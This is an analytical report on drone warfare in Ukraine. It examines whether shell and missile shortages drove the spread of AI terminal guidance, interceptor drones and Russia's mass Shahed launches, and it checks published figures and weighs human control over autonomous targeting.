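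If drones had cost the invented army $1,000 more per target than shells, it would have gone back to shells as soon as it could. A shortage can therefore lock in drones only for jobs that they do at least as well as the weapon they replaced. That fits the Ukrainian record fairly well. FPVs are still used to hunt single vehicles and soldiers near the front, but Ukraine has also built its own shell industry, and its gunners are still asking for shells that reach 30 kilometres.

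## Why targeting moved on board the drone in Ukraine

Since 2024, a growing number of drones in Ukraine have carried software that steers them during the last part of the flight, and a few models, most of them Russian, may now search for targets without a pilot. The software is mainly meant to counter jamming. It spread while shells were becoming easier to get, and the most detailed studies of it do not attribute its spread to a lack of munitions.

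### How jamming breaks the link

An ordinary FPV drone sends video to its pilot by radio, and the pilot sends back commands. A jammer drowns out those signals with noise on the same frequencies, and the pilot loses the drone. Kateryna Bondar's March 2025 CSIS paper, *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, draws on dozens of interviews with drone makers and Ukrainian officials and describes two kinds of Russian jamming. Portable jammers protect a valuable vehicle or position out to 200 or 300 metres, while larger stations disrupt much wider areas. The portable jammers are more disruptive than their short range suggests because they cut the link during the final approach, when the pilot has to steer most precisely.

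Pilots would lose some drones even if the enemy had no jammers. Hills and buildings block radio signals, and Ukraine's own jammers often interfere with Ukrainian drones. The video can also arrive two or three seconds late. A truck moving at 60 km/h covers 33 to 50 metres in that time, so the pilot is steering toward where the truck used to be.

The simplest response to jamming is to switch the radio to frequencies that the jammers don't cover. Molloy reports that jammers along the front still can't cover the full range of frequencies drones now use, though that could change if the enemy builds more jammers. Two other responses remove the radio link for the part of the flight where it matters most, and only one of them reduces the pilot's control.

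### Cable or software

A fibre-optic drone sends video and receives commands through a thin glass cable that it unrolls behind it. Jammers have no effect on it, so the pilot can steer by hand all the way to the target, even down a stairwell or into a cellar. Serhiy Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian specialist in electronic warfare, first documented Russian fibre-optic drones in March 2024, and Ukrainian units copied them within about a week, according to Molloy. One manufacturer told her that their company had built one in 2022 but that 500 metres of cable cost $1,000. By January 2026 both sides' fibre-optic drones typically reached 15 to 25 kilometres, and there have since been reports of 40 to 50.

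The spool of cable is heavy, so the drone carries less explosive, and the cable snags on trees. In the woods of Russia's Kursk region, Russian pilots had to fly so slowly that Ukrainian soldiers brought drones down with shotguns.

With terminal guidance, the pilot flies the drone by radio until a target comes into view, then locks on, and software follows the target in the camera image. If the pilot locks on from 500 metres away, the drone no longer needs the radio link when it enters a 300-metre jamming zone. NPR reporters watched a test near Kyiv in which the pilot locked on to an old car driving along a dirt road and let go of the controls, and the drone flew itself to the car (*How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war*, 2026).

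| Drone | Under jamming | Who picks the target | Who steers the last stretch |
|---|---|---|---|
| FPV drone with a radio link | The pilot usually loses it | Pilot | Pilot |
| Fibre-optic FPV drone | Nothing changes | Pilot | Pilot |
| FPV drone with terminal guidance | It continues if the pilot has already locked on | Pilot | Software |
| Drone that searches an area by itself | It continues | Software | Software |

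### How many drones carry the software

Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI guidance in 2024, according to CSIS. That was about 0.5 percent of the nearly 2 million drones built that year. Bondar told Breaking Defense (2025) that the real total might be much higher. She estimated that the armed forces wanted AI guidance on at least half of the drones they bought in 2025, which would have been about a million.

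Later evidence shows that the software spread, but not how widely. By October 2026 dozens of Ukrainian units were using one such drone, the Lupynis, whose software takes over for the last 500 metres, according to NPR. In its 2026 paper on defining autonomy, CSIS describes target recognition and help with navigation as already routine in Ukraine. Spending figures don't show how widely the software spread either. Contracts in the first half of 2026 were worth twice as much as a year earlier, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine contracted $8 billion in drones this year* (2026), but the total covers drones of every kind.

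### How much more often they hit

The best-known figures come from Bondar's 2025 paper for CSIS, which reports that the software raises the share of drones that reach their targets from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent and cuts the number crews need per target from eight or nine to one or two. Several people from different military organisations and companies told Bondar these figures were correct. But the figures are the impressions of people who use or sell the software, not results from a trial that flew both kinds of drone against the same targets.

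The improvement also depends on the pilot's skill. Bondar writes in her summary that the software makes a strike three to four times as likely to succeed, but that is true only for pilots who hit 20 percent of the time without it. For those who hit 10 percent, the same figures imply a seven- or eightfold gain. Drone operators told her that highly skilled pilots succeed 30 to 50 percent of the time by hand, so for them the software would make success 1.4 to 2.7 times as likely. Crews may also save the better drones for easier or more valuable targets, which would change the success rate regardless of the software.

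In early 2025, the software brought the drone within what operators called a reasonable radius of its target, so it could hit a tank but miss the weak point that would destroy it. A skilled pilot with a working link could aim for that point.

Ukraine's official count for 2025, about 27 strikes for every 100 FPV drones delivered, provides a rough check on these claims. If drones hit 15 percent of the time without targeting software and 75 percent with it, a fleet with software on half its drones would have made 45 strikes per 100 drones. At those hit rates, 27 strikes would mean that only about one drone in five had the software. Either Ukraine fell well short of half, or the software helps less than Bondar's interviewees believed, or many of the drones were still in storage at the end of the year.

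Some of the larger claims are exaggerated. Breaking Defense described the plan for a million AI-assisted drones as easily a twelvefold increase in killing power, but if half of a fleet hits four times as often and the other half doesn't change, total hits rise only 2.5-fold. Yaroslav Azhnyuk's claim to NPR that AI can make an army 10,000 times more effective is a sales pitch, since he runs The Fourth Law, the company that makes the Lupynis.

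### What a hit costs

The Fourth Law told CSIS that its guidance module cost about $50 to $100. The module is worth buying if it lowers the cost per hit, which is the price of the drone divided by its chance of hitting. The table uses illustrative prices of $500 for the drone and $100 for the module. The first three hit rates are the midpoints of the ranges that Bondar reports, and the last two are invented to show the cost per hit if the software performs poorly.

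| Drone and pilot | Price | Chance of a hit | Drones per hit | Cost per hit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pilot, no software | $500 | 15% | 6.7 | $3,333 |
| Highly skilled pilot, no software | $500 | 40% | 2.5 | $1,250 |
| Software, as reported | $600 | 75% | 1.3 | $800 |
| Software that only doubles the ordinary pilot's rate | $600 | 30% | 3.3 | $2,000 |
| Software that barely helps | $600 | 18% | 5.6 | $3,333 |

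For an ordinary pilot, the software pays for itself once it raises the hit rate from 15 to 18 percent. Whether it is worth buying hardly depends on the assumed price of the drone. If it multiplies the hit rate by five, it is worth buying as long as it costs less than four times as much as the drone, so a $100 module would be a waste only on a drone that cost less than $25. The module's price leaves out some expenses, such as a digital camera for drones that have an analogue one and the weeks one maker needs to adapt its software to a new model, but none of these looks large enough to change the conclusion.

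The software saves even more labour than money. Each flight needs a crew of three to six, so a hit that takes 6.7 flights uses the equivalent of 20 to 40 people each working one flight, compared with four to eight for a hit that takes 1.3 flights.

### Who controls the attack in practice

When CSIS studied Ukraine's drones, the country had no law or policy that defined autonomous weapons, and its armed forces had not put their plans for unmanned warfare into a written strategy. Officials and commanders described a shared understanding that machines can do anything that makes a unit more effective except decide to attack, and that operators should be able to override them. One of Molloy's interviewees says that there are "pretty substantial legal barriers" to letting drones choose and engage targets. This seems to conflict with the lack of a definition, unless the interviewee meant the general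 laws of war or another country's rules (some of Molloy's interviewees were Australian).

A pilot can override a drone after lock-on only while the radio link works, and terminal guidance is designed to continue the attack when the link fails. Under jamming, human control therefore ends when the pilot locks on. CSIS reports that the distance at which software can recognise a target has grown from 300 metres to about a kilometre in combat, and to two kilometres in ideal conditions. At 60 km/h, the speed that one of Molloy's interviewees gives for a drone in flight, a drone covers 300 metres in 18 seconds, one kilometre in a minute and two kilometres in two minutes. If pilots lock on as early as the software allows, nobody can call off the attack for up to two minutes, which is long enough for a soldier to surrender or a civilian to walk up to the target.

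A person can also keep the final decision while depending on the machine to make it. Software from a company called ZIR can automatically identify infantry, tanks and artillery, but also civilian cars and minivans. It can distinguish a van from a tank, but a camera image may not show who is inside the van. Мартищенко's *«Знайшов – уразив. Уже без оператора»* (October 2026; roughly, "Found it, hit it, no operator any more") describes how Ukrainian forces use AI and quotes praise for software that spots a target a kilometre away, even if the user can't see it. If a pilot approves a target that only the software has detected, the pilot has formally selected it but has little basis for disagreeing.

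Other Ukrainian operations have removed people from danger without handing decisions to machines. In December 2024, Ukraine attacked Russian positions near the village of Lyptsi with dozens of ground robots and FPV drones and no infantry. People steered all of the machines remotely, according to CSIS. The Liutyi, a long-range drone that reportedly carried out up to 80 percent of successful attacks on Russian oil refineries, can fly parts of its route by itself, but a person handles most of the final approach, which is the stage that terminal guidance automates on FPV drones.

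### Drones that search for targets

Bondar told Nover in 2025 that "killer robots" were not on the battlefield in Ukraine, at least not yet (*In Ukraine's AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots*). The evidence has since shifted, mostly on the Russian side. Her 2026 CSIS paper with Matt Mande names Russia's V2U as the drone closest to full autonomy and describes Russian developers as working on it without the ethical and regulatory limits that Western countries accept.

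*A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, August 2026) reported that Ukrainian investigators had found a commercial Nvidia computer and unencrypted object-recognition software in the drone's wreckage. This is good evidence of what the drone could recognise, but weaker evidence that no person chose the target, because a drone with terminal guidance can carry similar software. AIN's November 2026 study with the Molfar Intelligence Institute, *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ*, cites Ukrainian intelligence reports that some of Russia's long-range drones and cruise missiles can also search for and choose targets. Ukraine's intelligence services have an interest in portraying Russian weapons as reckless, but they can also examine the wreckage.

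Ukrainian companies are working towards the same capability. The Fourth Law told CSIS that it plans for a pilot to launch a drone and mark a point on the map, after which the drone would fly there, attack and return in radio silence. Azhnyuk told NPR that this kind of technology can already choose a target autonomously, while the head of his test team insisted that humans select the targets for the company's drones. If both statements are true, human control depends on how the company and the army choose to use the software. McAuliffe (2026), in *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones*, worries that battlefield incentives will push human targeting aside completely. President Zelensky has warned that AI could lead decisions on the battlefield as soon as 2027.

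Russia and Ukraine will also look for ways to defeat drones that they can't jam. LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток уже неможливо* ("It is now impossible to stop the development", 2026) discusses why jamming may lose its effect and what decoys can do against AI guidance. CSIS was more optimistic about the software, reporting that it could recognize decoys that fool people, but only if developers kept retraining it on new footage. Until developers update the software, a decoy that fools it could waste every drone running the same version, rather than the single drone lost when a pilot is fooled.

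### What caused the change

The sources most consistently name jamming as the cause. Molloy attributes both fibre-optic control and terminal guidance to it, and CSIS lists it among the main reasons why hand-flown drones miss. The timing also supports this explanation. Skydio, an American drone maker, told Bondar that its older reconnaissance drones struggled against Russian jamming when the full-scale war began in 2022, more than a year before Ukraine's gunners had to ration shells.

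Jamming alone doesn't explain the software, though, because fibre-optic cable solves the same problem and leaves the pilot in control. If jamming were its only concern, Ukraine might have spent all its money on fibre-optic drones, but it is buying more FPV drones as well. Mykhailo Fedorov, then the defence minister, said in early 2026 that purchases of both would rise significantly that year, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine doubles multicopter drone procurement in early 2026*.

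The shortage of trained pilots helps to explain why targeting moved on board. A fibre-optic drone still needs someone who can fly it by hand. CSIS reports that soldiers can learn to use the autonomous functions in 30 minutes to a day, while manual flying takes many hours of practice. By the hit rates above, a newcomer with good software would do better than an expert without it. Experts are also hard to replace, and Molloy reports that drone operators have become the enemy's first target. Ukraine is fighting a larger army, and Ukrainian officials told Bondar that taking soldiers out of direct combat was the military's central aim for technology. Terminal guidance helps by making pilots easier to train and reducing the number of flights, but each drone still needs a crew.

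Cheap processors made on-board targeting software affordable. Tomahawk cruise missiles were already steering by comparing camera images with stored pictures in the 1980s, according to AIN, but a small computer costing less than $100 can now do similar work on a drone that an army expects to lose. Ukrainian developers keep costs down by adapting open-source software and training small models on limited combat footage. If such computers still cost thousands of dollars each, Ukraine would probably have responded to jamming with more fiber-optic cable and more radio frequencies.

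Neither CSIS nor Molloy traces autonomy to a munitions shortage. Bondar lists the influences on Ukraine's progress towards autonomy as pressure from the enemy, the market, geopolitics and foreign export controls, especially China's ban on selling key drone parts to Ukraine. The export controls are a supply problem, but they affect parts rather than shells or missiles.

The shell shortage probably had little direct effect on the spread of onboard targeting software. When shells were scarcest, in early 2024, hardly any Ukrainian drones had the software, and most of its growth came as supplies recovered. The shortage may have had an indirect effect by leading Ukraine to use more drones, which gave Russia more reason to jam them and so made onboard targeting more useful. But the shortage probably brought those extra drones forward by months, and its indirect effect on the software can't be larger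 than that.

A shortage of drones is a more plausible explanation than a shortage of shells. If software lets one drone do the work of five, units with too few drones have a strong reason to want it. Fedorov said that units were regularly losing their reconnaissance drones and needed large numbers of them. But Ukraine's drone deliveries have grown every year, so the pressure to make each drone do more should have eased as the software spread. That pressure would be stronger in an army that could afford only a few thousand drones.

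Russia's record also counts against munitions shortages as the cause. Its army was much better supplied with shells than Ukraine's in early 2024, yet it fielded fibre-optic drones first and has gone further towards drones that choose their own targets. Russia had shortages too, and Molloy says it used its Lancet attack drones extensively to make up for the limits of its artillery. But if a lack of shells had pushed armies to hand targeting to software, Ukraine, with the worse shortage, should have gone further than Russia.

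## Interceptor drones as a substitute for scarce air defence missiles

FPV drones took over only part of artillery's work, but an interceptor drone can do almost the same job as an air defence missile against a Shahed-type attack drone. Interceptors are small, fast drones that ground crews send to destroy other drones in flight, and they usually cost a few thousand dollars each. Ukrainian units began using them at scale in 2024, after charities raised money to buy them, and started shooting down Russia's attack drones with them in 2025, according to Gwara Media (2026). Early on, one charity told the Kyiv Independent that the model it paid for had brought down about 25 Shaheds in three months. In February 2026 Oleksandr Syrskyi, then Ukraine's top general, credited interceptor drones with downing more than 1,500 Russian drones in a single month.

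### More drones than missiles

Russia launched nearly 7,500 drones at Ukraine in May 2026, according to a researcher quoted in the Kyiv Independent's *As Russia turns to jet-powered drones, Ukraine scrambles for new interceptor tech* (2026). Lockheed Martin's 2025 output of Patriot interceptors could have stopped at most 600 of them. New orders would not have helped soon, because CSIS's *How Quickly Can the DOD Rebuild and Recast the Munitions Industrial Base?* gives a lead time of 25 to 51 months for Patriots and similar American missiles. The Iran war also drained these stocks. In March, Horowitz and Kahn report, Zelensky said that forces in the Middle East had used more Patriots in three days than Ukraine had since 2022.

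Ukraine also had machine-gun crews, anti-aircraft guns, aircraft and jammers to use against Shaheds. An interceptor drone does not save a missile every time it hits, because a gun crew might otherwise have shot down the Shahed.

### From detection to impact

Before an interceptor drone can attack, someone has to find the target. Meduza's *Putin claims that Ukraine has no 'antidote' to Russia's new jet-powered drones* (2026) describes a network of radars, microphones that recognise the sound of a Shahed's piston engine, and optical and infrared cameras. In *Ukraine's Air Force explains rate of Shahed UAV interception* (Romanenko, 2026), air force spokesman Colonel Yurii Ihnat says it is practically impossible to engage a drone without radar. The crew's own equipment is simple. An Associated Press report in Newsday describes a team clipping antennas and sensors to a light stand and unpacking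 monitors from hard cases.

When a drone comes within range, an operator launches the interceptor towards it. The interceptor carries a video camera and a small computer, and in the models Meduza describes, software steers the last part of the flight. The operator decides to attack when launching the interceptor, which makes the weapon semi-autonomous, like an FPV drone with terminal guidance.

### Prices, output and crews

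In April 2026 the cheapest interceptor drones cost $1,200, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's $1,200 drone is getting an upgrade*. An adviser to the defence ministry gave an average price of up to $3,000 in The New Voice of Ukraine's *P1-Sun interceptors shot down over 3,000 Shahed drones in 2026* (2026). The Sting, made by the Ukrainian company Wild Hornets, cost about $2,300 in August, according to the Kyiv Independent. At that price, a crew could use 15 Stings to shoot down one $35,000 Shahed and still spend less than Russia did.

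By 7 January 2026 Ukraine was making 1,500 interceptor drones a day, according to UNITED24 Media (2026), a state-run outlet. At that rate it would have made about 42,000 in February, or 28 for every Russian drone in Syrskyi's count. Many interceptors probably flew against smaller drones near the front instead. RBC-Ukraine reports that Fedorov, then the defence minister, claimed interceptors had downed more than 33,000 drones of various types in March, and most of those cannot have been Shaheds.

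Colonel Yurii Cherevashenko, who commands the air force's unmanned air defences, said in February that interceptor production was not a problem and that staffing was the biggest one (Romanenko, 2026, *Interceptor drones down one in three Russian drones*). In April the air force had more than 300 interceptor crews. Only 66 of them had shot down more than ten Shaheds each that year, and 170 had shot down none. Ihnat explained that many crews were still training or waiting for equipment.

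### How many Shaheds they bring down

Figures for interceptor drones' share of kills in early 2026 range from 30 to 70 percent, but they measure different things. The January figure comes from The Economist, as cited by DroneXL (2026), and the May figure comes from a statement by Syrskyi on the Ukrainian news site Головне в Україні (2026).

| Period | Interceptor drones' share | Share of what | Reported by |
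|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | 70% | The 1,704 Shaheds that Ukraine destroyed | DroneXL |
| February 2026 | 70% | Shaheds over Kyiv and its outskirts | Gwara Media |
| End of winter 2026 | 30% | All Russian drones that Ukraine destroyed | Romanenko |
| 30 April 2026 | 50% | Russian drones shot down in one raid | Romanenko |
| May 2026 | More than half | Air attack weapons that Ukraine stopped | Головне в Україні |

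The figures of 30 and 70 percent can both be right. If the 1,500 interceptor kills in February were 30 percent of the total, Ukraine destroyed about 5,000 drones, presumably including decoys and reconnaissance drones. Seventy percent of 1,704 Shaheds is about 1,200, which is fewer than the 1,500 interceptor kills. All these figures depend on Ukrainian officials, though Meduza points out that videos of interceptions and photographs of wreckage support the general picture.

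Some claims about the growth of interceptor drones don't hold up. dev.ua's *Ukrainian interceptor drones have already shot down about a third* (2026) quotes members of a Ukrainian research unit saying that interceptors shot down only a handful of drones in November 2025 and more than 1,500 by early 2026, with growth of 20 to 50 percent a month. Even at 50 percent a month, a handful would less than quadruple in three months, far short of 1,500. Ukrinform's *Shahed drone interception rate doubled over past four months* quotes Fedorov saying that the interceptors' share of Shahed kills had doubled. His figure doesn't support the headline, because interceptors can take over kills from guns and missiles without any more Shaheds being shot down.

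Interceptor drones were still destroying a large share of Shaheds in the autumn. One model, General Cherry's Bullet, destroyed 1,200 in the month to late November, according to Militarnyi's *Over the Past Month, 1,200 Shaheds Were Shot Down Over Ukraine* (2026). That is equivalent to about a quarter of the Shahed-type drones Ukraine destroyed in October.

### Merops and the case for a shortage as the cause

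The United States adopted interceptor drones during the Iran war. Dan Driscoll, the US Army secretary, told a House subcommittee in April 2026 that the army had bought 13,000 Merops interceptor drones to counter Iran's Shaheds. CSIS reports that they cost less than $10,000 each and that their maker, the American-owned Perennial Autonomy, had already proved them in Ukraine. The order cost less than $130 million, about the price of 32 Patriot missiles. CSIS doesn't say how many Shaheds Merops has shot down, so the order shows that the army wanted the drones but not how well they work. Ukrainian interceptors and specialists also went to help defend US bases in the Gulf, and Ukrainian officials told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that governments in the region were seeking interceptors too.

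The Merops drone existed before the Iran war began, so the shortage cannot explain its invention. The shortage could explain the size and timing of the purchase, but the army faced thousands of Shaheds at the same time, and it would have wanted a cheap way to shoot them down even with full depots. Ukraine brought down 4,859 Shahed-type drones in October 2026. Using one Patriot missile on each would have cost more than $19 billion, which would have been too expensive even if the missiles had been available.

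Several accounts of the war in Ukraine say that air defence missiles ran short. UNITED24 Media says that foreign supplies could not keep pace with Russia's raids, forcing Ukraine to adapt. h.ua's *Україна збиває майже 60% реактивних «Гераней» за останні три місяці* (2026), which summarises a General Staff statement, says that short-range air defence is getting attention because of a lack of guided missiles. Fedorov stressed the price instead. An engineer on one of the interceptor programmes told the Kyiv Independent that the cost of Western missiles and their limited production were both reasons.

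Interceptor drones' share was highest around Kyiv, which is unlikely to be where missiles were scarcest, so good sensors and experienced crews may have mattered more than the shortage. Missile supplies have not recovered, so we can't tell whether Ukraine would go back to missiles if it had enough. The argument that a shortage sped up substitution is still stronger here than it was for shells, because Ukraine was short of guided missiles throughout the interceptors' rise and uses both weapons against the same targets.

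### Ballistic missiles and jet drones

Interceptor drones are far too slow to stop ballistic missiles, but they can shoot down Shaheds and so save Patriot missiles for that job. Ukraine intercepted 26 ballistic and hypersonic missiles between September and late November 2026, about 8 percent of those that Russia fired, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Ukraine intercepted only 8% of Russian ballistic missiles in recent months* (2026). This low rate suggests that Ukraine still has far too few Patriot missiles, even with those that interceptor drones have saved.

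Russia has also made interceptor drones less useful by switching to jet-powered drones that can reach 500 or 600 km/h. In May, when nearly all Russian drones had piston engines and flew at up to 185 km/h, Ukraine was stopping about 95 percent of them. Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi (2026), in *A war of drones*, count about 350 jets in June and 1,500 in July. In October, Ukraine stopped 66 percent of the jets and 89 percent of the ordinary Shaheds, according to the Armed Forces of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defence neutralised over 4,800 russian Shahed drones in October* (2026). Those rates fit the month's totals, 6,473 launched and 4,859 destroyed, only if about 3,900 of the drones were jets.

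Ukraine's interception rate against jet-powered drones has since improved. It was 77 percent in the last full week of November (Vivdych 2026, *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week*), and Ukraine's new commander-in-chief put it at 80 percent on 6 December (Fenbert 2026, *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says*). The size of the improvement is less clear because the September figures conflict. Zelensky said that Ukraine stopped about 55 percent of the 2,730 jet-powered drones launched that month, but the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defense intercepted more than 4,700 air targets in September* (2026) lists 1,935 destroyed, which would be 71 percent.

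Ukraine has gone back to expensive weapons for much of this work. F-16 fighters shoot down 40 percent of the jets, and the commander-in-chief said that Ukraine has trouble getting air-to-air missiles for the F-16s. At October's numbers, that share would be nearly 1,600 jets a month, which would take nearly 1,600 missiles at one each. American industry hopes to make just over 1,900 AMRAAMs, one of the F-16's main air-to-air missiles, in a year. Pilots can also use guns and cheaper rockets, so the real demand for missiles is lower, but still plainly large.

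Ukraine is building faster interceptors to counter Russia's jet-powered drones. The first jet-powered interceptor, the Alexa Spatium, entered service in August. Zelensky expected about 400 units of another fast model by the end of October, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Ukraine to build about 400 units of new model* (2026). That is about one for every ten jets Russia launched that month. The switch to jets also raises Russia's costs, since each one costs several times as much as an old Shahed.

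### How much the software decides

Fast targets give air defenders a reason to automate that attackers on the ground don't have. Jet drones can cut the reaction time of Ukraine's mobile fire groups from about a minute to as little as six seconds, according to *Ukraine's new interceptor drone moves toward mass production after first kills* (Katola, 2026). A drone at 500 km/h covers in 22 seconds the distance a Shahed at 185 km/h covers in a minute, so speed explains only part of the drop. The crews must also be noticing the jets later, perhaps because many of the microphones they rely on are meant to pick up piston engines.

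The shortage of crews is another reason to automate interceptors, and neither reason has much to do with missile stocks. According to Meduza, automated guidance makes interceptions more successful and reduces the skill operators need. In June 2026 Fedorov announced that an interceptor that automates 95 percent of the interception cycle had passed combat tests. Defence Blog's *Ukraine's drone hunters can't keep up with Russia's fastest drones* (2026) puts its price at about $3,500. If a Sting costs $2,300, the automated model is worth the extra money once it hits about one and a half times as often. A smaller improvement would be enough if it also saves scarce crews. The 95 percent figure does not show who decides to attack, because the remaining 5 percent could be the operator's approval or just setting up the launcher.

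Euromaidan Press reports that several Ukrainian companies are also working on swarms of interceptors. If a swarm divides up the targets by itself, the one person supervising it may approve the defence of an area without choosing which drones to destroy. The swarm would then be an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's definition.

But low cost has not always favoured automation. DroneXL reports that the Sting was ahead of more expensive semi-autonomous competitors in February 2026, and that Russia was experimenting with swarm tactics that confuse targeting software.

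### Machines as targets, and people

Letting software attack a Shahed draws less objection than letting it attack a soldier, mainly because nobody is on board. Much of the case against autonomous weapons concerns whether a person is a civilian, is wounded or is trying to surrender, and these questions do not arise with a Shahed. Some critics also hold that a machine should not decide to end a human life, however accurate it is, but this objection does not apply to destroying another machine. The International Committee of the Red Cross made the same distinction in 2021, when it recommended that states prohibit autonomous weapons that target people but only restrict those that target objects.

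If a pilot hesitates before attacking a person on the ground, that person may live, but if an operator hesitates before intercepting a Shahed, it may hit an apartment block. Requiring human approval for every interception could therefore lead to civilian deaths, which is one reason navies and air defence crews accepted automatic modes decades ago.

In practice, software can mistake a crewed aircraft for a drone. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. Ukraine's F-16s now hunt jet drones in the same airspace as its interceptors, and the drones increasingly fly at speeds similar to those of crewed aircraft. An interceptor that chose its own targets would have to tell the F-16s from the drones at night and within seconds.

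Ukraine's defence ministry says that the Alexa Spatium interceptor can attack helicopters and ground targets as well as drones. A rule that allows autonomy only against machines would therefore have to govern how a crew uses the interceptor, which is much harder for outsiders to check than its design.

Faster approval may leave less time to look for such problems. In September 2026 Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, ordered officials to treat delays in approving counter-drone equipment as an operational risk, according to *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026). His memo covers all counter-drone equipment, autonomous or not, and slow safety reviews are among the bottlenecks it targets.

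## Russia's Shahed drones and its missile supply

A missile shortage probably helps explain why Russia began buying Shahed attack drones from Iran in 2022, but not why it now launches thousands of them a month. Launches of armed drones rose about twelvefold in three years even though Russia's missile factories recovered. Russia also adopted FPV drones when it had far more shells than Ukraine.

### The shortage of 2022

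Russia fired more than 1,300 missiles in the first two months of the war, according to Meduza's *Ukrainian defense minister claims Russia has used up two thirds* (2022). In mid-October 2022 Ukraine's defence minister, Oleksii Reznikov, said that Russia had 609 of its 1,844 precision missiles left. By his count, 124 of 900 Iskanders, 272 of 500 Kalibr cruise missiles and 213 of 444 air-launched cruise missiles remained.

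Meduza pointed out that nobody had an independent tally to check the Ukrainian figures against, and Ukrainian officials had an interest in reassuring a country under bombardment that Russia was running out of missiles. Their estimates also differed slightly. Oleksiy Danilov, secretary of Ukraine's security council, called the country's intelligence "flawless" and put the remaining stock at 25 to 28 percent, while Reznikov's figures come to 33 percent.

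Even by the Ukrainian figures, the shortage was uneven. Interfax-Ukraine's *Occupation forces have 13% of Iskander, 37% of Kalibr* reported Reznikov's November estimate that Russia had 13 percent of its Iskanders left, 37 percent of its Kalibrs and about half of its Kh-101 and Kh-555 air-launched missiles. Mezha's *How many missiles are left in Russia* (2022) concluded that only the Iskander stock was critical. Slow drones are a poor substitute for ballistic missiles like the Iskander but a better one for cruise missiles, so Russia was buying a replacement for the missiles it had more of.

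Ukrainian officials still attributed Russia's use of the drones to the shortage. Kyrylo Budanov, then head of military intelligence, said a lack of missiles and their poor accuracy had forced Russia to use Iranian drones, and that Russia had ordered 1,700 Shaheds (Babel's *Russian terror with the use of drones can last a long time*). Reznikov gave the Kyiv Independent much the same explanation. Both men were describing an enemy's motives, and Iran denied supplying any drones.

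The timing fits their explanation. Russia launched its first few Shaheds in September 2022, after seven months of heavy missile fire. On 17 October it launched 43, and the 28 aimed at Kyiv killed five people, according to the Kyiv Independent.

Russia kept firing missiles, though. CSIS's *The Geography of Coercion* (2026) counts about 510 launches in October 2022, about 250 of them Shaheds. The other 260 or so were missiles, more than Russia fired in an average month of 2025. Ukrainian intelligence estimated the following spring that Russian factories were making 67 missiles a month. Even with that resupply, the 609 missiles in Reznikov's estimate would have lasted only about three months if Russia had kept firing at October's rate and drawn only from that stock. The stock lasted longer partly because Russia also fired air defence and anti-ship missiles at targets on land.

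The best evidence of substitution comes from the spring of 2023. Shaheds made up around 40 percent of Russia's long-range weapons in the first three months of that year and 61 percent from April to late June. CSIS's *Russia Isn't Going to Run Out of Missiles* (2023) attributes the change to Russia using up its prewar stocks. It also correctly predicted that Russian factories would keep making missiles despite sanctions.

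### Where the launch figures come from

Nearly all counts of Russian launches come from the Ukrainian air force, which publishes the results of each raid. CSIS's *Russian Firepower Strike Tracker* uses Petro Ivaniuk's dataset, which CSIS checked against official numbers. The Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance's *Ukrainian War Tracker* relies entirely on the air force's social media, because no other primary source publishes consistently. Two datasets may therefore agree only because their compilers copied the same posts correctly.

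The sources agree closely on drone totals but not on missile totals. For October 2025, *Russia's Intense Air Campaign in October* (CSIS, 2025) gives about 5,300 drones, 74 cruise missiles and 148 ballistic missiles, while Kyiv Dialogue's *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol. X* gives 5,298 drones, 162 cruise missiles and 108 ballistic missiles. For November 2026, *Ukrainian Armed Forces OWA UAV attacks in Russia* (Owl Insight, 2026) lists at least 159 missiles launched and at least 194 destroyed, so one of those figures must be badly wrong.

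Statements by politicians are less reliable than the air force's counts. Zelensky said that Russia had used about 400 Shaheds by 26 October 2022, well above the CSIS count. On 16 November 2026 Ukraine's prime minister, Serhii Koretskyi, said that Russia could launch up to 6,500 jet-powered drones that month (Myronyshena, 2026). Owl Insight's count for night raids over the whole month was about 2,800.

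The drone totals also include decoys, many of which carry no explosives. Ukrainian officials have published an approximate number of strike drones only since September 2025. Anokhin (2026), in *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine*, puts strike drones at about 60 percent of the total. If every drone in October 2022 was armed, the number of strike drones rose twelvefold by October 2025, from about 250 to 3,063, while the total including decoys rose twenty-one-fold.

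### Missile output recovered and drone launches kept rising

Ukrainian intelligence estimated in May 2023 that Russia was making about 60 cruise missiles, five Iskanders and two Kinzhals a month. *How many more missiles does Russia have* (Shumlianskyi, 2026), which draws on Ukrainian estimates, reports that Russia made 87 Kh-101 and 29 Kalibr cruise missiles and 65 Iskander-M ballistic missiles in July 2026. By these estimates, monthly cruise missile output nearly doubled and Iskander output grew thirteenfold.

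Ukrainian officials had a reason to stress Russia's weakness in 2022 and its strength by 2026, when they were asking allies for interceptors. But Shumlianskyi also counts at least 1,858 missiles fired at Ukraine between January and 27 August 2026. Russia could hardly have fired that many, on top of nearly 2,000 in 2025, if its factories had still been making 67 a month.

| Month | Shahed-type drones and decoys | Missiles | Drones per missile |
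|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | About 250 | About 260 | 1 |
| October 2024 | About 1,900 | 75 | 25 |
| October 2025 | About 5,300 | 222 | 24 |
| November 2026 (night raids) | 6,421 | At least 159 | Up to 40 |

The first three rows use CSIS counts and the last uses Owl Insight's. Between October 2024 and October 2025, drone and missile launches both roughly tripled. If Russia had been using drones to make up for a missile shortage, it should have needed fewer drones as its missile supply recovered.

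The steepest rise in launches also came late, two years after the shortage that supposedly prompted Russia to buy the drones. Russia launched about 130 drones a week before September 2024 and about 1,100 a week within six months, according to CSIS's *Drone Saturation*. Launches then levelled off at around 5,300 a month from the summer of 2025. They dipped to 4,442 in January 2026, according to the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung (2026), a German political foundation, and passed 6,400 in both October and November.

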